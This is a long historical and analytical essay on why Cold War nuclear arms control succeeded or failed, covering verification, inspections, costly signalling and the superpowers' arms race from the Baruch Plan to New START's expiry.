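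Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right, a better sequence of steps would not have saved the Baruch Plan. A nuclear war in 1946 would have ruined only the Soviet Union, so Stalin then had far more reason to fear losing the rivalry than to fear a shared catastrophe.

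The commission adopted the plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a Peter Kihss dispatch reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, but the plan was never carried out. Time's *The Inflexibles*, written during the final round, put some of the blame on Baruch, who treated any change to his text as sacrilege and gave Gromyko three days to agree. It also pointed out that a nation wicked enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. The long quarrel over the veto therefore mattered less than it seemed to, and even a more patient negotiator would have had to ask one side to go first.

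### The hotline and the partial test ban

For the next decade, the Soviet Union turned down anything that would let Americans look inside it. In July 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air. Moscow rejected it two weeks later. The Soviets had few long-range weapons at the time, and keeping their number and location secret was one of the main ways to protect them.

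Ending nuclear tests looked more promising. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt, on condition that the United States and Britain followed (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). After a last rush of tests on both sides, all three stopped. The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. McDonnell blames technical doubts about checking a ban, domestic pressure to test again, and each government's wish to make the other look bad.

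The hotline, which the two governments agreed on in June 1963, raised none of these difficulties. During the missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full, and both leaders feared that such delays could start a war. Neither could gain by cheating on a teleprinter link, and either would know at once if it stopped working. The agreement was therefore close to pure coordination in Stein's sense. It also didn't limit the weapons either country could build.

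A test ban restricted what each side could do, so each wanted to be able to detect violations by the other. Atmospheric tests scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far outside the testing country. Underground tests leave only a tremor, and in 1963 seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. Inspectors would have had to visit the site to settle doubtful cases.

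The United States had at first asked for about twenty inspections a year. By early 1963 it had come down to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three, and believed that American negotiators had told his side this would be enough. To see why the number mattered, suppose that a country has 100 doubtful tremors a year and inspectors choose among them at random:

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
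|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 percent | 27 percent |
| 7 | 7 percent | 53 percent |
| 20 | 20 percent | 90 percent |

Real inspectors would have done better than the table shows, because they would have picked the most suspicious tremors. Even so, the table makes the dispute look less petty. A government facing three visits could expect to get away with a few tests, but one facing twenty could hardly hope to run a whole program undetected.

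But a secret underground test would not have let either side win a war. The gap between three inspections and seven was tiny compared with the catastrophe both leaders had nearly caused in October, and they still could not close it. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators expected the Soviets to cheat. Soviet negotiators said compulsory inspections would amount to espionage.

The superpowers banned the nuclear tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory and left underground tests alone. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, ended most of the fallout that had frightened the public, but it did much less to slow the development of weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the understanding that a vigorous underground program would continue, and both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

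### How an inspection can expose a state to attack

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors who can see whether a base contains forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why arms control is rare, is incomplete in their view, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

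In their model, one state can secretly build arms and the other tries to detect it. With the discount on future payoffs left out, the arming state will keep an agreement if

[λ + *t*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, *G* is what the state gains if it does, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is what the state risks. *S* is the total the two sides save by having an agreement. The state can lose its share of *S* either because the new weapon appears and reveals the secret work, or because the other side detects the work before the weapon appears, which happens with chance *t*.

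Suppose λ is 10 percent, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. The temptation is 4, and *t* has to be at least 33 percent to outweigh it. If the state could build the weapon twice as fast, with λ at 20 percent, *t* would have to be 88 percent. If λ were still 10 percent but the weapon were worth only 20, no monitoring would be needed. Weapons that are slow to build and make little difference are therefore the easiest to limit.

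Shared fear raises *S*, because an agreement saves both sides more if an arms race might end in disaster for both. Raising *S* from 10 to 20 in the first example cuts the monitoring required from 33 percent to 11 percent. But the fear has to be of the race itself. If a leader dreads nuclear war but thinks another hundred missiles will hardly affect the chance of one, that dread adds little to *S*.

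*t* also has a ceiling, above which inspection reveals so much that the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the agreement. If the ceiling is 25 percent and the requirement is 33 percent, no level of inspection will satisfy both governments, even if neither intends to cheat. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections, because spies and newspapers could report on a ship that took years to build in the open. They could not limit armies or air forces the same way, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness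 of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing that Britain could help it against Germany.

Iraq in the 1990s is a harsher example. Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at the palaces where he lived and at the office that had concealed the programs and also ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had put people on the inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons.

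American and Soviet officials knew about the trade-off early on. A 1951 CIA report concluded that freer inspections would leave the Soviets less able to hide things but would also reveal more about the United States. Coe and Vaynman also cite a secret 1963 American paper, which judged that the Soviets mainly feared inspectors would find targets for a first strike. Moscow did not object to inspection in principle, since in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets.

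Governments' public proposals are a poor guide to what they would have accepted. American officials sometimes called for sweeping inspections they would not have wanted at home, knowing that the Soviets would refuse and take the blame.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Washington and Moscow found it easier to agree on limits for other countries than on limits for themselves. By the mid-1960s, both feared that if many countries had nuclear weapons, one of those countries might start a war that drew them in. The Soviets most feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and they objected to an American plan for a NATO fleet whose mixed crews, including Germans, would share control of nuclear missiles.

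McDonnell considers the removal of this obstacle the critical and often overlooked bargain behind the treaty. Between 1964 and 1966 the Johnson administration let the proposed fleet lapse, and the Soviets in effect accepted the existing arrangement, in which American nuclear weapons stayed in Europe under American control. West Germany did not get the bomb, and because both superpowers kept what they had, neither had to fear that the other had gained an advantage.

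The treaty they opened for signature in July 1968 also avoided the inspection problem. States without nuclear weapons had to accept international inspectors, but the five recognized nuclear powers did not. The Soviet Union could support strict monitoring of German reactors without letting anyone into its own. In exchange, the states without nuclear weapons got a promise of help with civilian nuclear energy and a vaguer promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

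Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that much of Cold War arms control served to contain challenges to American and Soviet dominance, which both governments thought could upset the balance and bring them into conflict. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this description well. China and France, which already had the bomb, stayed out until 1992, and India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The treaty is good evidence that rivals will cooperate to keep a dangerous technology from others, but weak evidence that they will give up any of it themselves, since the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing.

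### Missile defenses and launchers in 1972

In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Soviets were building a missile defense around Moscow. McNamara argued to Kosygin that missile defenses would only lead to more missiles. As McNamara later told it, Kosygin turned red, pounded the table and said that defense was moral and offense was immoral.

Kosygin's reaction was understandable, because missile defenses save lives if war comes, and most people find it odd to be told that protecting a city is provocative. McNamara's own government wavered too. Three months later, he announced a light missile defense against a possible Chinese attack.

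Yet in May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. Emanuel Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), credits the arms control ideas that American experts had passed to their Soviet colleagues. But by 1969 the Senate had narrowly approved an American system, and the Soviets faced competition from better radars and computers. Even a Soviet leader who still agreed with Kosygin might have wanted to call off a race he expected to lose. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration also had mixed motives, using the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at once.

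Neither government had to trust the other much. A nationwide missile defense needs enormous radars that take years to build, and satellites can photograph them. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviets denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The Americans had plenty of time to respond to the violation, and the treaty survived.

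The other half of the 1972 agreements, known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Coe and Vaynman compare it with a similar American proposal of 1964, which failed. The 1964 freeze would have covered the missiles themselves and required inspections, which the Soviets refused and American officials privately disliked. By 1972 satellites could reliably count silos and submarines, so the negotiators limited those and dropped the inspections. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

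The comparison supports their theory, but it is not a clean test. American satellites had been returning film since 1960, so what changed between 1964 and 1972 was how much they could see. More important, the Soviets were far behind in 1964, and a freeze would have kept them there. By 1972 they had caught up. The cameras improved over the same years that the balance became more equal, and either change might have been enough to alter the Soviet answer.

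Counting launchers also put no limit on warheads. Both countries could replace a single-warhead missile with one that carried several, each aimed at a different target, without adding a launcher. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, 1,650 in all, and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, nearly 5,000 more. The Soviets followed in the mid-1970s with larger missiles that could carry up to ten. These accurate multiple warheads made a first strike more tempting, so SALT I did not limit one of the most dangerous parts of the arms race.

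The difficulty of monitoring explains some of this, since a satellite cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, on terms that would have suited itself. The American proposal included inspections. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which the Americans had nearly finished and the Soviets still had to complete.

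A ban on missile flight tests was a third possibility, and Coe and Vaynman's theory does not easily explain why the two countries never agreed to one. Each watched the other's tests by radar from outside its territory, and many arms control supporters thought they could police a ban without inspections. If so, the trade-off was mild, and the theory predicts a deal. More likely, there was no deal because the Americans had a lead and did not want to give it up. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of missiles with multiple warheads would mean.

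### The INF Treaty and its inspections

By the early 1980s, new Soviet SS-20 missiles could hit cities and bases across Europe. American Pershing IIs, stationed in West Germany from late 1983, threatened to reach the Soviet leadership within minutes. Both missiles left so little time to check a warning that they made an accidental war more likely.

Satellites could not verify a limit on these missiles, which were small and traveled on trucks, often at night. The United States therefore proposed inspections at any time and in any place during the first round of talks. The Soviets refused because they believed the purpose was to study their other weapons. American officials then began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories, including stealth technology and advanced radars. Insiders called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because the Soviets could have used it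 to demand access to a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA wanted no on-site inspections at all.

Engineers provided part of the solution. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 left the same Soviet factory in similar canisters, and the missiles differed in the size of their second stages but not in their first stages. American scientists designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage without revealing anything else about the missile. Inspectors could then check for banned missiles without opening a canister or walking through the plant. Some cheating would still have been possible elsewhere, but both governments considered that risk acceptable.

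The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about secrecy. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would find Soviet divisions weak and disorganized and "see all that shame". The civilians overruled him. They had decided the generals were protecting their own reputations more than the country. Gorbachev himself could also learn from the inspections.

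After that the talks moved quickly. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), the Soviet Union offered a separate deal on these missiles on February 28, 1987. Gorbachev had previously insisted that any deal also limit Reagan's missile defense program. By July his negotiators had accepted data exchanges and on-site inspection in principle. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show them at times proposing more intrusive inspections than the Americans wanted. Some of these offers may have been bluffs, since Moscow knew that Washington had grown nervous about its own demands.

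Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It eliminated every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Banning them all made checking easier, because a photograph of a single missile would prove a violation. A total ban can also raise the reward for cheating if one hidden weapon would be decisive. A few dozen hidden SS-20s, though, would not have changed the outcome of a war, because each country still had roughly ten thousand long-range warheads. Those remaining warheads also meant that the treaty did little to reduce the damage a war would do.

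### Gorbachev's concessions and American trust

Verification reduces the need for trust but does not remove it. Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification?* that letting in inspectors meant accepting vulnerability. The Soviets had refused to let them in for forty years. Washington had to decide whether Gorbachev wanted a calmer relationship or a pause in which to recover.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the terms used here, this means believing that the rival is playing a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma. Speeches cannot create this trust, since an expansionist state can make the same speeches. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd shows that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks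 for mutual cooperation. They do so through costly signals, which are acts that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take.

Suppose that giving up a class of missiles leaves a state 3 units worse off if its rival does not respond. If the rival does respond, the calmer relationship is worth 10 units to a state that wants only security, but only 2 to an expansionist, which has given up some of its means to expand. The security-seeker will give up the missiles if it sees at least a 23 percent chance of a response, while the expansionist will do so only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance. Between those figures, only the security-seeker acts, so its rival can infer that it wants only security.

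The observer's belief then moves according to how often an expansionist would have done the same. Say that American officials start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the Soviet Union wants only security, and that a security-seeker would certainly make the gesture:

| How often an expansionist would do the same | American belief afterward |
|---|---|
| Always, as with a speech | 20 percent |
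| Half the time | 33 percent |
| One time in twenty | 83 percent |

One dramatic concession can do as much as many small ones. Three separate medium-sized concessions would raise the figure from 20 to 67 percent.

Gorbachev made several dramatic concessions. In the INF Treaty he gave up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan did, and he dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French missiles on the Western side. He began withdrawing from Afghanistan in 1988. That December he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, giving up forces he would have needed to invade the West. In 1989 he let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall. An expansionist might have signed the INF Treaty for appearances, but it is hard to imagine one giving up Poland and East Germany.

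The order of events limits what this theory can explain. Kydd calls the INF Treaty the first important costly signal from Moscow, so signals of this kind cannot have produced the treaty. Most of the trust came afterward. By the theory's arithmetic, even a peaceful state will not make the gesture if it sees less than a 23 percent chance of a response. Rivals as suspicious as Reagan's Washington and the Kremlin may have no signal "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending", though Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the hopeful view that a well-meaning state can always find one.

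Domestic reform offered a way around the trap. In December 1986 Gorbachev let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile, while also loosening censorship. He expected these policies to help the Soviet economy whatever Reagan did, so he could adopt them without trusting Reagan. Americans who traced Soviet aggression to Soviet ideology could also treat the reforms as evidence about Soviet foreign policy. But the Soviet Union was also running short of money, and some of Washington's apparent reassurance may have been relief at a rival's decline.

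### What had to join the fear

| Attempt | Main shared fear | Loss if the other cheats | Means of checking | Competition left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | A future atomic war | Enormous | Inspectors inside both countries | Almost none in atomic weapons |
| Hotline, 1963 | War through slow messages | None | The link itself | All of it |
| Full test ban, 1963 (failed) | Fallout and the arms race | Modest | Disputed inspections | Weapons already tested |
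| Partial test ban, 1963 | Fallout and the arms race | Small | Debris, from outside | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear powers | Small | Inspectors in other countries | Both superpowers' arsenals |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972 | A costly race and a first strike | Small for years | Satellites | Multiple warheads, bombers |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | War on a few minutes' warning | Small | Narrow inspections | Long-range weapons |

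Under every agreement that succeeded, an honest state could discover cheating and still have time to respond. Secure retaliatory forces gave states that time under the later treaties, because no violation of SALT I or the INF Treaty could quickly have destroyed either side's ability to strike back. Neither side had such a force in 1946. Time to respond is the condition that shared fear can least replace, because a government that could lose everything to a single successful violation will keep its weapons even if it dreads them.

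Checking compliance also had to be safe for the state under inspection. The failure of the full test ban is the best evidence of this, because the two sides agreed on nearly everything else and cheating would have gained them little. In other agreements, they got around the problem either by limiting only what they could see from outside or, in 1987, by building an instrument that could detect only one thing. The drawback of the first method was that the limits depended more on what was visible than on what was dangerous. Negotiators limited silos instead of warheads and atmospheric tests instead of all tests.

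An agreement was possible only if its terms left neither side clearly behind. McDonnell lists this as one of three conditions for nuclear cooperation between great powers, along with long time horizons and cheating that is hard to hide. A rough balance was enough, and it often depended on weapons the agreement did not limit. The United States could accept about 1,050 land-based launchers to the Soviet Union's 1,600 because it was ahead in bombers and multiple warheads, which SALT I did not limit. A more complete treaty might have been impossible because it would have limited those too.

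There are only seven cases, and conditions drawn from them will naturally fit them. Some of the conditions also arrived together, as satellites and Soviet parity did before 1972. But the timing of the last treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, is strong evidence that fear alone was not enough. The danger of these missiles was most vivid in November 1983, when the Pershings arrived, and the Soviet delegation responded by walking out of the talks. The two governments signed the treaty four years later, when both were less afraid.

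## The case that the rivalry never stopped

When McNamara said in September 1967 that attacking the United States would be suicide, the Soviet Union had about 8,000 nuclear warheads. By 1986 it had at least 40,000. If the fear of shared catastrophe had outweighed the rivalry, both arsenals should have stopped growing once each side could destroy the other. Here are the two stockpiles year by year, in thousands of warheads:

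| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 22 | 2 | 1974 | 29 | 17 |
| 1962 | 26 | 3 | 1975 | 28 | 19 |
| 1963 | 28 | 4 | 1976 | 26 | 21 |
| 1964 | 29 | 5 | 1977 | 26 | 23 |
| 1965 | 31 | 6 | 1978 | 24 | 25 |
| 1966 | 31 | 7 | 1979 | 24 | 28 |
| 1967 | 31 | 8 | 1980 | 24 | 30 |
| 1968 | 30 | 9 | 1981 | 23 | 32 |
| 1969 | 28 | 11 | 1982 | 23 | 34 |
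| 1970 | 26 | 12 | 1983 | 23 | 36 |
| 1971 | 26 | 13 | 1984 | 23 | 37 |
| 1972 | 27 | 14 | 1985 | 23 | 39 |
| 1973 | 28 | 16 | 1986 | 23 | 40–45 |

The Pentagon has declassified the American figures. The Soviet ones are outside estimates, which differ most on the peak. Both sets of figures include artillery shells, depth charges and other short-range weapons, so they are far higher than counts of long-range weapons alone. *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, a collection of such counts, cites the Federation of American Scientists' estimate that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986.

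The American column peaks at 31,255 in 1967 and is a quarter lower by 1986, but that decline is weak evidence of restraint. Many of the weapons retired were short-range or obsolete, and in the same period the United States was putting multiple warheads on its long-range missiles.

Some of the Soviet growth was catching up. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) notes that the United States led the buildup by six to ten years and at its fastest added about 5,000 weapons a year. But the Soviets passed the American total in 1978 and then added at least 15,000 more. Kristensen and Norris, who track the world's arsenals, calculate that countries have built about 125,000 warheads since 1945, roughly 97 percent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. That is far more than the two ever had at once, because both kept replacing old weapons with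 better ones.

The later fall in warhead numbers is also hard to explain as restraint brought on by fear. The United States had 22,217 warheads when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and 5,113 twenty years later. Washington and Moscow could still destroy each other throughout those years, but they feared war less than they had in 1983. The big change was the collapse of the Soviet Union, which ended most of the rivalry. The Soviet total began to drop earlier, under Gorbachev, but most of the reduction came after the rivalry faded.

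### Why both sides kept looking for an advantage

According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, which the political scientist Jervis did much to develop, secure arsenals should end this kind of competition. The reasoning is that once neither side can win a war, extra weapons add nothing, so rivals can stop racing and worry less about allies and territory.

Lieber and Press (2021) argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that rivals kept competing because a second-strike capability is harder to get, and easier to lose, than the theory assumes. A government that has one today may not have it in ten years. It may also doubt that its nuclear threats will stop a conventional invasion, so it still wants allies, armies and friendly territory.

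Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) makes the case in detail for the United States between 1969 and 1979. The obvious problem with the theory, he writes, is that the superpowers "don't appear to have believed it". Washington bought accurate missiles to destroy Soviet silos, planned for a long nuclear war, and occasionally tried to build missile and civil defenses. According to the theory, all of this was pointless. Even Jimmy Carter's administration, which accepted much of the theory in 1977, changed its mind and was pursuing weapons to destroy Soviet forces about a year later.

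Green's most surprising evidence concerns submarines, which most analysts thought nobody could find. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), which he wrote with Austin Long, describes American efforts to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. The Navy listened with microphones on the seabed and towed behind ships, and intelligence agencies intercepted Soviet radio signals. A former senior intelligence official told Green and Long that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal". In a 2017 article, they argued that Soviet leaders took the danger seriously and never felt as secure as the theory predicts.

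Their claims about what the Americans could do are less certain than they sound in summary. Andrew Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires the research but warns that skeptics will object to how often the argument relies on words like "likely" and "could have". Nobody ever tested whether the Navy could sink a whole fleet at once, and one former official's confidence is weak evidence that it could. The evidence that the United States pursued this ability is much stronger. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, show that American naval strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war.

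A calculation shows why such efforts could drive an arms race without making war attractive. Suppose Soviet planners want 100 warheads to survive any attack. If the Americans can destroy 95 percent of the Soviet force, the Soviets need 2,000 warheads. If better tracking raises that share to 98 percent, they need 5,000. Soviet planners cannot estimate the share to within three percentage points, so they have good reason to build for the worse case. But if they stay at 2,000 warheads, 40 will still survive the better attack. Forty warheads on American cities would be the worst disaster in American history, so the president has hardly more reason to strike than before.

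Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) debate Green's book in *Roundtable XXIII-11*. Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory of the nuclear revolution, concedes that the Soviets had some grounds to doubt their future ability to retaliate, and that the theory needs qualifying. But he points out that Soviet submarines were most exposed when the land missiles were still safe, and that the Soviets deployed mobile missiles as their silos became vulnerable. A 1972 American study found that as few as 35 Soviet land-based missiles might survive an attack by improved Minuteman missiles. Glaser notes that Green does not say whether the study counted the missiles on submarines. Green accepts that the stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War.

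Green replies that a state can benefit from even a partial ability to disarm its rival. A rival that is unsure its forces would survive must spend money protecting them and may be more careful about starting a crisis. The state's allies may also feel safer. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, but that promise was hard to believe if keeping it meant the destruction of American cities. Vipin Narang suggests that the need to make the promise believable may have been a major reason for the American buildup. Green largely agrees, though he found only some direct evidence that officials in the 1970s connected the two.

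The reviewers' doubts are most persuasive about crises. Fiona Cunningham finds little sign that American leaders worked out how a partial advantage would make the Soviets back down when they could still destroy several American cities. In the documents, officials want better weapons but seldom explain what they would do with them.

### Arms control as part of the competition

John Maurer's *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), a history of the talks that produced the agreements of 1972, argues that the Nixon administration used those talks to steer the race toward things Americans did well. He therefore disputes a point that defenders of the precedent might make, that the treaties at least show the two governments trying to stop. The Soviet Union could build large numbers of big missiles, while the United States was better at accuracy, computers and quiet submarines. A cap on launchers limited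 the Soviet strength but not the American ones.

Green reaches a similar conclusion by asking what each political system could manage. Soviet leaders could extract enormous resources from their economy for the military, but American presidents had to get money from Congress, so they had reason to limit the number of weapons and compete on quality. He quotes Defense Secretary James Schlesinger telling his British counterpart that "an attractive aspect of cruise missiles" was that they made verification harder, which would have been a drawback to someone whose main aim was to end the race.

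*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) extends the argument to the START I treaty talks of the 1980s and early 1990s. Both governments said they wanted strategic stability, a balance that gives neither side a reason to strike first or build more. They disagreed about which weapons threatened it. According to the article, the 1991 treaty adopted the American definition and helped tip the nuclear balance against Moscow.

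Glaser thinks Green has underestimated the American military's part in this. A treaty needed the Senate's approval, and the Senate listened to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation in the first talks, recalled that the military on both sides wanted to keep multiple warheads, and that this greatly reduced the chance of a ban. Kissinger reportedly left out limits on multiple warheads because the Pentagon would not tolerate such limits. Green answers that he read thousands of documents and found that civilian leaders repeatedly chose these weapons on their own initiative. Both can be right, because a president who wanted these weapons had no reason to overrule generals who also wanted them.

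An agreement can help a government compete with its rival and still reduce the danger. The ABM Treaty spared the United States a race in missile defenses that Congress might not have funded, and it protected each side's ability to retaliate. Competitive motives may make a treaty easier to sign, because each government can tell its hawks that it got the better of the deal. But those motives also make treaties a poor measure of how much the two sides feared a shared catastrophe.

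### Whether the competition was a mistake

Jervis knew about the arms race when he developed the theory. He attributed it to officials applying ideas from earlier wars to nuclear weapons, a habit he called "conventionalization". Destroying as many of the enemy's weapons as possible makes sense with tanks, but much less sense when the few left over can destroy the attacker's country.

Nina Tannenwald, writing in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's work, finds that this explanation has held up well. An American official might think nuclear superiority useless but worry that the Soviets believed in it, and so want more weapons to impress them. Soviet officials could then take the new weapons as evidence that the Americans believed in superiority. In 2018 the Trump administration criticized Russia for planning to use a few nuclear weapons to end a war on favorable terms. In Tannenwald's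 view, it then adopted much the same strategy to correct Russian misperceptions.

There is good evidence that each side misjudged the other. In the late 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", in which accurate Soviet missiles could wipe out the Minuteman force. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, traces the American buildup that followed largely to that fear and argues that the window never existed. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. The Soviet high command wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons at "all costs", but it believed America's land-based missiles were meant for a first strike.

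Which side is right matters for the precedent. If the race was a mistake, better information and franker talks could have stopped it sooner, and future rivals could do better. If Green is right that racing was worthwhile, both governments could have understood everything perfectly and still raced. There is some evidence for each view. The American fear about Minuteman was largely mistaken, but the Soviet fear for submarines had a real basis. A government cannot easily tell during a race whether its fears are justified.

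China used to be the best example for Jervis's side. For decades it kept a small force meant only for retaliation and did not try to match the superpowers. Cunningham wrote in 2021 that a book about Chinese nuclear strategy would probably be called "The Revolution that Succeeded". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the Chinese arsenal at about 350 warheads that year. Its estimate for 2026 is 620 (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). China may only be protecting its ability to retaliate against better American missiles and defenses, which would fit the theory with Glaser's qualifications. But the buildup makes it harder to argue that the arms race was peculiar to the United States and the Soviet Union.

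### Other explanations for restraint

Even where the superpowers did hold back, something other than fear of nuclear war may have been responsible. The simplest alternative is cost, since missile defenses were expensive and both governments had other uses for the money. But cost can't explain why neither side used the weapons it had already paid for. And if cost had been decisive, the poorer country should have stopped first, yet the Soviet Union kept adding warheads through years of economic stagnation.

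The politics of détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s, explains more about the timing of the 1972 agreements. Leonid Brezhnev wanted Western trade and acceptance of Europe's postwar borders. Nixon wanted Soviet help with ending the Vietnam War and a success to show voters, and he signed the agreements less than six months before an election. Détente had collapsed by 1980, but some of the restraint it had produced in building weapons lasted longer. Both governments largely kept to the limits of the next treaty, SALT II, until 1986, although the Senate never approved it.

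Public protest affected what leaders said and sometimes what they did. Fear of fallout helped bring about the test ban of 1963. In a radio address in April 1982, Reagan said for the first time that a nuclear war could not be won, and immediately told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. A huge crowd marched in New York that June for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. Neither stopped Reagan's buildup. In West Germany, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against the Pershing missiles in October 1983, and parliament approved them in November. Protest is also partly a result of shared fear, so it competes less directly with shared fear as an explanation than cost does.

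In the late 1980s, the political scientist John Mueller made the more radical argument that the superpowers would have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons, because both remembered the Second World War and were satisfied with the borders it had left them. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is worse to think about, but anyone reasonably content with life would avoid both.

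Mueller is right that the superpowers had little reason to invade each other, but they were not satisfied everywhere. Khrushchev spent years trying to push the Western powers out of Berlin, and he put missiles in Cuba. Jervis replied to Mueller in 1988 that leaders had started conventional wars before in the hope of a quick victory with few losses. Hitler had done so with the First World War in living memory. Nuclear weapons made that hope very hard to hold. Mueller's argument is stronger for the years after the early 1970s, when both sides had formally accepted the division of Europe, than for the dangerous years before.

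Nuclear weapons also helped create some of the crises that they kept from becoming wars. Washington and Moscow both dreaded nuclear war, but they still used the risk of it to bargain. Gavin points out that the United States could defend West Berlin, a hundred miles inside enemy territory, only by threatening nuclear war. In July 1961 Kennedy read a memorandum by Schelling on how to do this. Schelling advised that if fighting broke out and the West was losing, the United States should use nuclear weapons for "a war of nerve" and choose targets for the message that hitting them would send to Moscow.

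Tannenwald's own explanation for the absence of nuclear war is a moral taboo. Her best evidence comes from wars in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where it lost tens of thousands of soldiers, or against Iraq in 1991. Some American leaders felt the constraint and resented it. In March 1953, during the Korean War, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow "have to be destroyed".

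Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain these cases, although North Vietnam did have nuclear-armed friends. American officials also doubted that the bomb would work well in a jungle. The taboo may also be weaker than it looks. In survey experiments published in 2013, Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if they expected it to work much better than a conventional one. The taboo and the fear of ruin both discouraged the superpowers from using nuclear weapons against each other, so we cannot tell from Cold War history how much each contributed.

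### What happened in 2026

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, even though mutual assured destruction still held between the United States and Russia. This suggests that the threat of mutual destruction is not enough to sustain limits on building weapons.

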